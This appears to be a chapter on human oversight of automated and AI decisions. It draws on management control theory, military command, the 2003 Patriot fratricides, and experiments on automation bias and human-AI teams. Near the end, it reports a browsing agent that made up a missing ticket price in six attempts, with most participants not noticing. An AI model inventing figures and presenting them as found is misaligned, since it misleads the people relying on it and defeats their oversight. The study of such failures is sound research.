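Tests of Kerr and Jermier's theory have mostly given disappointing results. *Do substitutes for leadership really substitute for leadership*, by Podsakoff, Niehoff and colleagues, suggested that weak scales for measuring the substitutes might be partly to blame, a problem similar to the trouble Shaw's judges had with goal clarity. *An exploration of substitutes for leadership* offers another explanation, that earlier samples were too narrow. Using a broader sample, it found that the effect of a leader's behaviour depended on the substitutes present. Premise (2) similarly implies that what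 an overseer can achieve depends on the task, so researchers who tested it on a narrow range of tasks could easily miss a real effect.

### A test in 54 shops

Ouchi's scheme has done better, at least as a description of what organisations choose. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, studied how small specialty shops in a suburban Californian shopping centre paid their sales staff. She approached all 95 and got usable answers from 54 managers. In most of these shops, one or two salespeople also answered. She counted a salary or hourly wage as control by behaviour, because the shop pays for the work itself, and a commission as control by output. Commissions made up at least 30 per cent of pay in every shop that used them.

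She expected shops to pay salaries when the job was programmable, meaning that someone could specify in advance what a salesperson should do. She measured programmability by how much service customers received, how much effort they put into a purchase, how long a salesperson spent with each buyer and how long the job took to learn. She treated jobs with higher values on any of these as less programmable.

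Programmability was the best predictor of how the shops paid their staff. Together with the ease of watching the staff, the cost of running a commission scheme and the riskiness of the trade, it accounted for 49 per cent of the variation. A model using these four factors classified 45 of the 54 shops (83 per cent) correctly, whereas guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 61 per cent. The price of the goods and the share of men on the staff, both of which earlier research had linked to the level of pay, added almost nothing.

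However, the study shows which form of control the shops chose, not whether it worked. Eisenhardt picked retailing partly because competition ought to push shops towards efficient methods, but she did not compare how well staff performed under each kind of pay. She also measured the model's accuracy on the same 54 shops she had used to fit it, so it would probably be less accurate elsewhere. She left out control by shared values, which matters little in shops with high staff turnover and few promotions.

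She also found that small chains, for which commissions were expensive to administer, supervised their staff more closely instead. This suggests that an organisation that cannot measure output can compensate by watching the process. But Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, had concluded from a study of employees at five levels of hierarchy that the two forms of control are not substitutes. If they are right, an agency that cannot judge a system's output may gain little by inspecting the system's procedure more closely.

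*Organizational control and project performance* tested a model of how different forms of control, alone and in combination, affect performance. Its survey of Australian construction contractors and information-services companies supported eight of nine hypotheses. This is closer to evidence that control works than studies of how controls are chosen, but project performance is very different from the share of wrong decisions that a supervisor catches. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations* argues that theories of control are incomplete for complex work such as developing an information system, because the choice of control also depends on knowledge of the task. If the same is true of oversight, one official may be able to check a decision that another cannot.

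### Why an uninformed superior approves

Economists have modelled what happens when the person in charge knows less than the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a manager and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike until someone investigates. The manager has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, the subordinate has probability *e*, and each can raise that probability by working harder. The manager's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth *αB* to the manager on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more their interests agree.

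1. If the manager has learned the values, she picks her own favourite and gets *B*.
2. If only the subordinate has learned them, he proposes his favourite.
3. The manager expects *αB* from this proposal and nothing from refusing it. If she picked another project blindly, she might choose a disastrous one. She therefore approves.
4. If neither has learned the values, they do nothing.

The manager's expected payoff, before the cost of her effort, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. If *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.5, she makes an informed choice in 20 per cent of cases, approves the subordinate's proposal in 72 per cent, and does nothing in the remaining 8 per cent. Although she has the right to decide in every case, the subordinate has real authority in 72 per cent of them. Her expected payoff is 0.56*B*.

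She could raise it by investigating more, but each unit of *E* gains her only (1 − *αe*)*B*, or 0.55*B* in the example. If the subordinate always had a proposal and it was almost as good for her as her own favourite (*α* = 0.95), the gain would fall to 0.05*B*. A good subordinate therefore makes checking less worthwhile. This differs from automation bias, because an overseer who weighs the evidence correctly may still approve a proposal unread if the likely gain from reading it does not justify the effort.

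A manager's decision to investigate depends partly on how much effort it takes to become informed, which is low for a benefit payment and high for an asylum summary. Workload and urgency matter too. Aghion and Tirole show that a manager with many subordinates has less attention for each, and that she investigates less when a delay would leave a product less time to earn money.

The argument in step 3 assumes that the proposal won't make the manager worse off. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that if it could, an uninformed manager would approve it only after the subordinate disclosed evidence that ruled out the harmful project. This evidence must be what they call hard information, which the other party can verify immediately and without effort. References to the transcript would make the claims in an asylum summary somewhat easier to verify, but they wouldn't reveal omissions.

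The overseer's choice depends on how much harm a faulty summary does. Suppose that 9 per cent of summaries are faulty, a good one is worth one unit and a faulty one does *h* units of harm. Using every summary unread is worth 0.91 − 0.09*h* on average, which is positive unless *h* is greater than about 10. An omission that led to a wrongful refusal of asylum could easily do that much harm, but the applicant would suffer it while the official saved time. The manager in the model bears her own losses, so the model probably understates how tempting it is to approve decisions about other people.

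### Rewarding the part that someone can measure

Some parts of the overseer's own job are also easier to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how this affects incentives, using the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers have limited attention, and a bonus for test scores makes basic skills more rewarding to teach, so they may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

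In their model, the best rate for such a bonus is *B*₁ − *kB*₂ if the measurement is exact. Here *B*₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on the measured part of the job, *B*₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured part, and *k* is the effort that the teacher withdraws from the unmeasured part for each unit added to the measured part. If *B*₁ is 10 and *k* is 0.5, the best rate is 6 when *B*₂ is 8. It falls to zero when *B*₂ is 20, even though the measured work is valuable and the measurement is exact. The formula assumes that the teacher would put some effort into the unmeasured part without a bonus.

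Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case, in which a builder remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. Suppose the builder is willing to work eight hours a day for a fixed fee and divide them as the owner asks, and the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on detail and the hours spent on speed. Four hours on each give a value of 4. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, the builder may work ten hours but will spend them all on speed, so the value will be zero. This result depends on two strong assumptions, that the builder finds both kinds of effort equally tiring and that the job is worthless without attention to detail.

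An agency can count how many cases a reviewer closes, but it usually doesn't know how many errors the reviewer missed. Penalties for missing production targets, like those a member of Congress criticised at the Veterans Affairs hearing, therefore encourage reviewers to work faster and check less. The problem should be worse for unstructured tasks, because without a standard the agency cannot easily find missed errors even by reviewing the cases again. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. In the asylum trial, specialists screened the summaries before caseworkers used them, which is close to this arrangement.

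### Controls for people applied to software

These theories are about people, and some of the controls they describe depend on what people want. A commission works because a salesperson wants money. A laboratory can trust its scientists partly because they share the norms of their profession and care what colleagues think. Software has no career to protect and shares no norms in the same sense, so an organisation probably cannot control it in these ways.

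Choosing a language model after testing several resembles selecting staff, and training one resembles teaching recruits the values of their profession. But a hospital that relies on a doctor's integrity can draw on long experience of how medical training shapes people. Organisations have much less experience of how training shapes a model's behaviour in untested cases, so their trust has to rest mainly on measured outputs. This limits the comparison with clan control, which Ouchi proposed for work whose outputs nobody can measure. When a caseworker summarises an asylum interview, the Home Office can rely partly on the caseworker's training and sense of duty, but it cannot rely on these in the same way when GPT-4o writes the summary.

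Measuring outputs does not require a theory of motive. A wrong payment counts as a program's error whatever caused it. In Ouchi's tin-can plant example, managers watch the machines, which have no motives, as well as the workers.

In some respects, software is easier to control than people. Eisenhardt points out that staff on commission usually expect extra pay for bearing the risk of bad luck, and that without this cost the choice between behaviour and output control depends on which is cheaper to measure. Software doesn't need this extra pay, and it doesn't resent surveillance. Ouchi warns that close monitoring can alienate employees, who then need even more supervision.

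In the model of formal and real authority, one drawback of intervening also disappears when the subordinate is software. A human subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, so a manager who checks more gets less initiative from him. Aghion and Tirole conclude that it is best for a firm to overload its managers somewhat, because this makes a promise not to interfere credible. Expecting to be overruled doesn't reduce a program's effort, so overloading its overseer has no such benefit. But the reasons for approving a proposal unread still apply, because they depend on the effort the overseer must spend on checking, not on the subordinate's motivation. Here, *α* can represent how closely the system's output matches what the overseer would have chosen.

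Controlling software by its behaviour is harder than the example of the tin-can plant suggests. Engineers can record every calculation that a language model makes, but they don't know which calculations produce a good summary, so even a complete record doesn't give them a procedure to check against. They can't control the software by its output either if there is no accepted measure of a good summary. The organisation can still apply clan control to the overseer, if not to the software, by choosing a conscientious person and training them well.

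## What military studies of crews and command show

Armed forces also have to choose who leads a crew, and they paid for much of the early research on the question. Fiedler's contingency model, in which task structure is one of three features of a leader's situation, drew partly on studies of bomber, tank and anti-aircraft crews. In an interview for the Tobias Center, a leadership institute at Indiana University, Fiedler recalled that earlier researchers had tried to predict leaders' performance from a trait or attitude. He proposed instead that different situations suit different leaders.

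### What Fiedler's model predicts

Fiedler measured a leader's style by asking him to think of everyone he had ever worked with and describe the person he could work with least well. In the version for the Belgian Navy, the leader rated this person on 20 eight-point scales, such as friendly to unfriendly, and Fiedler added up the ratings. Leaders with high scores, who describe even this person fairly kindly, tend to be permissive and considerate, while those with low scores tend to be directive and to control the task closely. Fiedler then correlated the leaders' scores with their groups' performance, so a negative correlation means groups did better under directive leaders.

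Splitting each of the three features into two levels gives eight situations. Fiedler ranked good relations with the group as the most important feature in making a situation favourable, followed by a structured task and then formal power. He reasoned that even a low-ranking leader can control a group whose task comes with detailed instructions, and that a well-liked leader doesn't need rank. The table gives the median correlations Fiedler reported, as compiled by Shiflett (1972), in *The Contingency Model*.

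| Relations with the group | Task | Leader's formal power | Median correlation | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Structured | Strong | −0.52 | 8 |
| Good | Structured | Weak | −0.58 | 3 |
| Good | Unstructured | Strong | −0.33 | 12 |
| Good | Unstructured | Weak | 0.47 | 10 |
| Poor | Structured | Strong | 0.42 | 6 |
| Poor | Structured | Weak | none | 0 |
| Poor | Unstructured | Strong | 0.05 | 12 |
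| Poor | Unstructured | Weak | −0.43 | 12 |

Directive leaders do best when the situation is very easy or very hard for them, and considerate leaders do best in between. The effect of task structure depends on how well liked the leader is and how much formal power he has. For a well-liked leader with little formal power, moving from a structured to an unstructured task changes the correlation between leadership style and group performance from −0.58 to 0.47, so considerate leaders do better than directive ones on the unstructured task. When a well-liked leader has strong formal power, directive leaders do better on both kinds of task. The model therefore predicts which style suits a task, but it does not predict that supervision generally works better on structured tasks.

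The crew studies used performance measures with clear standards, such as practice bombing accuracy for bomber crews and time to hit a target for tank crews. Fiedler's early report *The influence of leader-keyman relations of combat crew effectiveness* (1954) dealt with the leader's relations with the "keyman", the member whose work the task depends on most. The samples were small. According to Shiflett, each correlation Fiedler reported came from 6 to 22 groups, and most came from 8 or fewer.

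### The Belgian Navy experiment

Fiedler tested the model under controlled conditions in Belgium, using the ship-routing and letter-writing tasks. He formed 240 recruits and 48 petty officers into 96 teams of three, which all worked on the same day. Petty officers, who averaged about ten years of leadership experience, led half of the teams and had the final say in any disagreement. Recruits led the other half, where every decision had to be unanimous and all three men had to sign the answer sheets. In half of the teams, all three men shared a first language. In the rest, a French speaker led two Dutch speakers or a Dutch speaker led two French speakers.

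Teams led by petty officers did no better overall than teams led by recruits. Average scores on the first route problem were almost identical, although petty officers did better with men who shared their language and recruits did better with men who did not. Fiedler thought that differences in both rank and language made communication harder, and that men led by a fellow recruit may have taken more responsibility for the work.

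Fiedler mentions only in explaining his scoring that 62 of the 96 teams handed in a route that broke a stated rule on the first route problem. Their errors included running out of fuel, missing a port and leaving out a compulsory leg. Someone with the instructions and the table of distances could have caught any of these by checking the route leg by leg. The teams made these errors even though the task was structured and either an experienced leader had the final say or three men had signed the answer. However, the teams had only 20 minutes, and Fiedler had deliberately divided the material between three sheets so that nobody could do the work alone. A leader may have had neither the time nor the information to check. The teams made fewer errors on a second, similar problem.

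Showing that a route broke a rule was also easier than judging how much the error mattered. Fiedler found no objective way to set penalties for errors, so three raters each devised their own method of adding miles to a faulty route. Their scores correlated at between 0.86 and 0.95, about as closely as those of the judges of the recruiting letters.

The results fitted the model less well. They roughly followed the predicted curve, but considerate leaders had their greatest advantage when the leader was well liked, had weak formal power and had a structured task, which is where the earlier studies had most favoured directive leaders. Fiedler called the match far from satisfactory and suspected that his structured and unstructured tasks differed too little. He got a better fit by scoring each situation with weights that he and his colleagues had chosen by judgement. They gave three points each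 to a shared language, good relations and strong formal power, and one or two to a structured task. He acknowledged that this version needed further testing.

### Tests of the model

Small samples make the correlations unstable, as Shiflett pointed out. If six groups rank in the same order on the leader's score and on performance, the rank correlation is 1. If the best and worst groups changed places in one of those rankings, the correlation would fall to −0.43. With six groups, a correlation must reach about 0.89 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. At most two of the 48 correlations in the Belgian experiment are that large, and chance could easily produce two.

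Graen and colleagues concluded in 1970 that non-significant results cast "grave doubt" on Fiedler's model. Shiflett thought this criticism too severe and argued that Fiedler would have done better to use a more powerful statistical method. He was more concerned about the measure of leadership style. A single score implies that a leader who cares more about the task must care less about people, whereas other research treated these as separate qualities that one leader could have.

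Shiflett also reanalysed a study by Hardy with 28 observations in each of the four situations where relations are good. In three of them, the correlations had the predicted sign, at −0.46, −0.28 and 0.52. In the other, with a structured task and weak formal power, the model predicted a negative correlation but the result was 0.28. The Belgian results had also contradicted the model in this situation. Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, were also divided. Strube and Garcia found strong support for the whole model in 1981. In 1985, Peters, Hartke and Pohlmann found that laboratory studies supported it in every situation except the one with good relations, a structured task and weak formal power, and that field studies supported it less well.

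This research measured which leadership styles went with good performance, not whether superiors caught wrong decisions. A crew can bomb accurately because its members make few mistakes or because its leader corrects them. Even the Belgian error counts include only the mistakes left in the final answers, so they cannot give a detection rate. Applying Fiedler's results to the oversight of machines is therefore an inference, and a large one, because a leader's manner towards colleagues has little effect on a program.

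### Orders that leave the method open

A commander faces a problem closer to the overseer's when subordinates are out of sight and events move faster than reports. One solution is to specify in detail what each unit must do, when and how. Another is mission command, in which the commander states the operation's purpose and intended result but leaves the method to subordinates.

Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge until noon, and the enemy crosses the river elsewhere at ten. A company that knows only its orders will keep guarding the bridge, but one that also knows the purpose was to keep the enemy out of a nearby town can move to block the new route.

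In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld argued that an army with too little information can either try to gather and process more, or organise itself so that its parts can work with less. He favoured the second because no amount of information removes uncertainty from war, and central control increases the need for information. One of his examples is the British attack on the Somme in 1916, in which headquarters worked to a detailed timetable and could do little to adjust it after losing contact with the advancing troops.

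Mission command allows for many paths to a solution, so it depends all the more on a clear goal. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) lists commander's intent, shared understanding and mutual trust among its principles. Under this doctrine, commanders keep tighter control when a unit is inexperienced or when the situation is predictable enough to direct in detail.

Under mission command, subordinates make most decisions without anyone checking them individually, and oversight takes place mostly before and after. Beforehand, subordinates explain their plans to the commander, who can check whether they have understood the intent. The commander also sets limits, such as boundaries between units, areas where nobody may fire, and rules on when to use force. These limits apply even if the commander never learns about a particular decision. Afterwards, the unit reviews what it meant to do, what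 happened and why.

This arrangement works only if people really agree on the intent. Pounds and Fallesen (1998), in *Problem Solving of Mid-Career Army Officers*, interviewed 82 officers about their solutions to tactical problems. Most officers rated identifying a specific goal as important to their thinking, but remarks in 58 of the transcripts showed that their goals differed widely. Pounds and Fallesen concluded that telling officers to use a particular strategy does not ensure that they all apply it to the same content.

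One officer described such a case from his own experience. His platoon had to find and watch an enemy intelligence unit, but lost contact with the company commander and then heard other friendly troops under fire. He had to choose between continuing the mission and going to help. Either choice could fit a reasonable view of what the commander wanted, so a superior who had stated only the task would have had trouble calling either one wrong. However, the officers in the study discussed problems in interviews, and a unit that has planned and trained together may agree more closely.

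### How experienced officers decide

Even when an officer knows the intent, there may be no time to compare several ways of carrying it out. Research on naturalistic decision making examines how experienced people decide in real work, often with unclear goals, poor information and very little time. Klein (1997) reviewed this research for the US Army in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*. The field's best-known model came from interviews with fire commanders about 156 decisions they made at more than 30 incidents. They made over 80 per cent of these decisions in less than a minute. The commanders reported comparing no options, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare at least a few.

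Klein's explanation, the recognition-primed decision model, runs as follows.

1. The commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar type, which brings to mind reasonable goals, the cues to watch, what should happen next and a typical response.
2. If something doesn't fit, the commander tries to construct a story that accounts for the evidence.
3. The commander imagines carrying out the typical response.
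4. If it would work, the commander acts at once. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to repair it, and considers another response only if the repair fails.

Across studies of tank platoon leaders, firefighters, design engineers and military planners, the model accounted for 50 to 95 per cent of experienced people's decisions. Officers handling air defence on American cruisers compared options in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

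An overseer who works this way will judge a machine's output by whether it fits a familiar pattern and seems workable. This check can be fast and effective for someone with long experience. But the machine now supplies the first option, and an overseer who finds no flaw in it has no reason to think of another. If the machine also describes the situation, the overseer may see a familiar pattern that isn't there.

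The research does not show how often such decisions are right. Klein explains that it concentrates on tasks with no right answer and therefore treats experts' strategies as the standard. That is a sensible way to describe expertise, but it does not measure what share of bad decisions an expert would catch. Recognition also requires familiarity. Pounds and Fallesen report that officers with unfamiliar problems often compared the features of several options, so an overseer new to a type of case may need more time than the fire commanders did.

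*Training Methodology for Logistic Decision Making* (Brecke and Garcia, 1995), written for the US Air Force, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that people try to reduce before they commit to a course of action. They may be uncertain about the situation, their goals, or their options, including whether they have thought of every option and what each would lead to. Goal uncertainty corresponds closely to low goal clarity, and uncertainty about options is more likely when a task has many paths and solutions. Uncertainty about the situation is a gap in the problem's starting point, which none of the four properties measures.

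### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system made fatal mistakes under this kind of uncertainty. The Patriot detects and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can engage them automatically while a crew supervises. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

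On the first occasion, the crew saw an aircraft that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and it appeared to be coming towards them. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of other air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

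The British board of inquiry concluded in its 2004 findings that the system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also criticised the rules for firing in self-defence and the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

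In the second case, the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, and that this order was enough to launch the missiles because the system was in an automatic firing mode. If so, the people supervising the system did not get a separate chance to approve the shot.

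A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that the Patriot batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. In this war, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1.

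That ratio matters even if the system is usually right. Suppose it mistakes one friendly aircraft in every thousand for a missile and identifies every real missile correctly. There would be four false alarms for each real missile, so a crew that trusted every missile classification would be wrong four times out of five. A crew trained mainly to expect missile attacks would be badly prepared to doubt those classifications.

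Like the court prediction, the decision to fire looks structured but is hard to verify in time. The goal was clear, the crew could only fire or hold fire, and only one choice was right. But the crew had to check the system's classification mostly against information from the same system, and they had no reliable way to show it was wrong before they fired.

Time pressure contributed to the loss of the Tornado, since a short delay would probably have prevented it. But waiting is dangerous if the track may be a missile aimed at the crew. A working identification signal, or a link to a unit that knew where the Tornado was, might have prevented the loss without giving the crew more time. The crew therefore lacked the means to verify the track as well as the time.

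### AI that advises commanders

Newer military systems also advise officers on what is happening and what to do. In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), Probasco, Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that such systems can help commanders understand a situation and decide faster. They warn of biased data and automation bias, and call for a clearly defined scope for each system and thorough training for its operators.

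A defined scope helps an overseer notice when someone uses a system for work its developers never tested, but some of the system's outputs can still be harder to check than others. If a system labels a vehicle as hostile, there is a right answer, but an officer needs a source other than that system to confirm it, as the Patriot crews did. If a system proposes a plan for moving a brigade, dozens of plans may be acceptable, and nobody can show in advance that this one will succeed.

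The officer can still check parts of the plan, such as whether the vehicles have enough fuel, whether the bridges can carry them and whether the route stays within the unit's boundaries. Similar checks would have caught the Belgian teams' routing errors, but they don't show whether the enemy is where the plan assumes. An officer who has only the system's own map cannot find that out by studying the plan for longer.

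## Do people catch more machine errors in structured tasks?

If the four properties determine how well an overseer can judge a decision, as premise (2) holds, overseers should catch a larger share of a machine's errors when the goal is clear and the answer is checkable, without rejecting more sound decisions. Testing this requires the detection rate and the false rejection rate for tasks that differ in structure. None of the studies below was designed for this purpose, and several measure something else that is easily mistaken for error detection.

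### Joint performance and error detection

The largest body of evidence compares people working with AI to people alone and AI systems alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguished decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, from creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended, such as a text. They compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone, and expressed the difference in standard deviations.

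The combinations of human and machine did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and by 0.27 in decision tasks. In creation tasks they did better by 0.19, but this estimate comes from only 34 results and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

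Joint performance can fall even when people catch many errors, so this result may not contradict the prediction, even though choosing from fixed options sounds more structured than writing a text. Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a person who rejects its answer always gives the other one. With a detection rate *d* and a false rejection rate *f*, their joint accuracy is (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ed*. The person improves on the system only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. When the system is usually right, even a low false rejection rate can cancel out the gains from a high detection rate.

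Joint accuracy can be a poor measure of how many machine errors people catch, as an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the help of a system that was itself right 73 per cent of the time. By the formula, they could have reached 69 per cent by catching none of the system's errors and wrongly rejecting about 5 per cent of its correct answers, or by catching every error and wrongly rejecting 42 per cent of the correct answers.

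The same experiment included a task in which people identified birds in photographs, again with a system that was right 73 per cent of the time. People scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the system. They must have caught at least 63 per cent of the system's errors, because it was wrong in 27 per cent of cases and they scored 17 percentage points higher than it did. Both tasks have one correct answer, but a person can compare the bird in a photograph with the proposed species, whereas a hotel review contains little that could show whether its writer stayed there. This result fits the prediction if verifiability is the property that matters. It fits equally well with Vaccaro and colleagues' preferred explanation, that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

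The division into decision and creation tasks also doesn't match the division into structured and unstructured ones. The court prediction is a decision task that nobody can verify in time, while the change to the payment system is a creation task that an overseer can test. Pooling tasks by whether people choose or create therefore mixes checkable and uncheckable work in each group.

Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered more than the type of task. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. A later analysis of generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, suggests that this may explain part of the contrast between decision and creation tasks. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and ended up with 420 papers. People with AI did better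 than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. The AI clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks, so a person had less to add to the AI's decisions. The researchers describe these comparisons between types of task as exploratory, and they checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

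Even so, both analyses are evidence against a simple version of the prediction, because people worsened the results of systems that outperformed them even when the task had a fixed set of options and often a single right answer. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how formal oversight usually works. An agency whose system outperforms its officials could therefore get less accurate decisions by letting them make the final decision. It might still want an overseer, because average accuracy gives harmless and disastrous errors the same weight.

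### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how experienced staff respond to wrong output in real cases. The county's hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case. The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some inputs as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

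The workers investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15 per cent in the second.

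The workers often departed from the wrong scores, even though whether a child will come to harm is about as hard to verify as whether a defendant will return to court. This appears to count against the prediction, but the fault affected the inputs, and the workers could see the correct records and hear the call itself. They could therefore check much of the information behind a score, though not whether the child would come to harm. A task that is hard to verify overall can evidently contain parts that an overseer can check.

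The workers may also not have detected any errors. A worker who gave every score modest weight, and relied mainly on the call and the records, would depart from wrong scores more often than from correct ones without suspecting a fault. The tool did influence the workers, who investigated 58 per cent of the truly high-risk cases before its launch and 71 per cent afterwards, but this is consistent with partial reliance on the score. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and a "correct" score is only what the tool should have calculated, which may itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety.

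De-Arteaga and colleagues also notice a pattern in earlier research. Studies of automation bias mostly involve diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft or a disease in a patient, where someone could in principle establish the truth. Studies of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, mostly involve forecasts. If this pattern reflects how people behave rather than what researchers chose to study, low verifiability may raise the false rejection rate more than it lowers the detection rate.

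### Wrong alerts and difficult mazes

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an Australian experiment in which the answers were very easy to check. The researchers asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The students had a standard drug reference on the screen, and the researchers told them to double-check the system's alerts and to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

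Each student worked without alerts from the system, with alerts that correctly flagged the dangerous drug, and with alerts that missed that drug and flagged a safe one. The simple scenarios contained six pieces of information and three drugs, and the complex ones contained seventeen pieces and eight drugs. In some simple scenarios, the researchers interrupted the students with a dose calculation. The table shows how many students avoided the dangerous drug.

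| Scenario | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 54% | 93% | 21% |
| Simple, with an interruption | 45% | 92% | 21% |
| Complex | 52% | 91% | 25% |

Wrong alerts cut the detection rate by more than half, and neither complexity nor interruptions made a significant difference. The students also failed to prescribe the safe drug in 64 per cent of the scenarios in which the system wrongly flagged it, compared with 7 per cent when there were no alerts. People may therefore not use an authoritative reference even when the goal is clear and the reference is within easy reach.

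Yet the experiment offers little evidence on whether task structure matters, because every scenario was equally structured. Lyell and colleagues varied how much the students had to check, but not the means of checking. They also designed the experiment to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect of complexity. And the system flagged a safe drug whenever it missed a dangerous one, so some students may have overlooked the real danger while dealing with the false alert.

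Difficulty did matter in a series of maze experiments. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) recruited 731 people online to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. In the first experiment, the mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more of the AI's wrong answers as the mazes got harder.

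Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so a person could check it by following the line. The highlighting made no difference in the small and medium mazes, but people accepted fewer wrong answers with it in the largest ones. Later experiments in the series varied how hard the explanation was to follow, for example by replacing the highlighted line with written directions such as "left, up, right". People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow.

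All these mazes have nearly the same structure by Shaw's definitions. The goal is clear, one exit is correct, and anyone can prove it by tracing the route. The effort of checking varied, but Shaw's scale of verifiability doesn't measure that separately. The experiments therefore suggest that this effort can matter even when the four properties stay the same. They probably overstate how much an explanation helps, because the simulated AI's explanations always revealed its mistakes, while a real system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

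The effort of checking may also explain why complexity had no effect in the prescribing experiment. A larger maze makes a single answer harder to check, whereas a longer list of drugs adds more answers that each still take one look at the reference. A student who has decided to trust the alerts will skip that look whether there are three drugs or eight. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in their participants, rewards and kinds of error.

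### Checking an agent's work

An agent that searches the web is harder to check than either of these systems, because it can make a mistake at any of dozens of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a record of its actions. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

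In the first study, participants used the agent for three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participant and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

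This order is roughly what we would expect from the four properties. Anyone can compare a shopping cart with an order, but finding a missing recipe means searching the website again. The aquarium question didn't specify whether the family lived in Washington State, where residents pay less, or on which days they would visit, although prices changed from day to day. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three participants noticed. But these figures combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to catch them, so the agent may just have made fewer mistakes when ordering pizza.

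The study also shows why error detection is hard to measure when a goal is unclear. Some participants changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the results. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. In such cases the researcher and the overseer count different things as errors, and an overseer who knowingly accepted an error can appear to have missed it.

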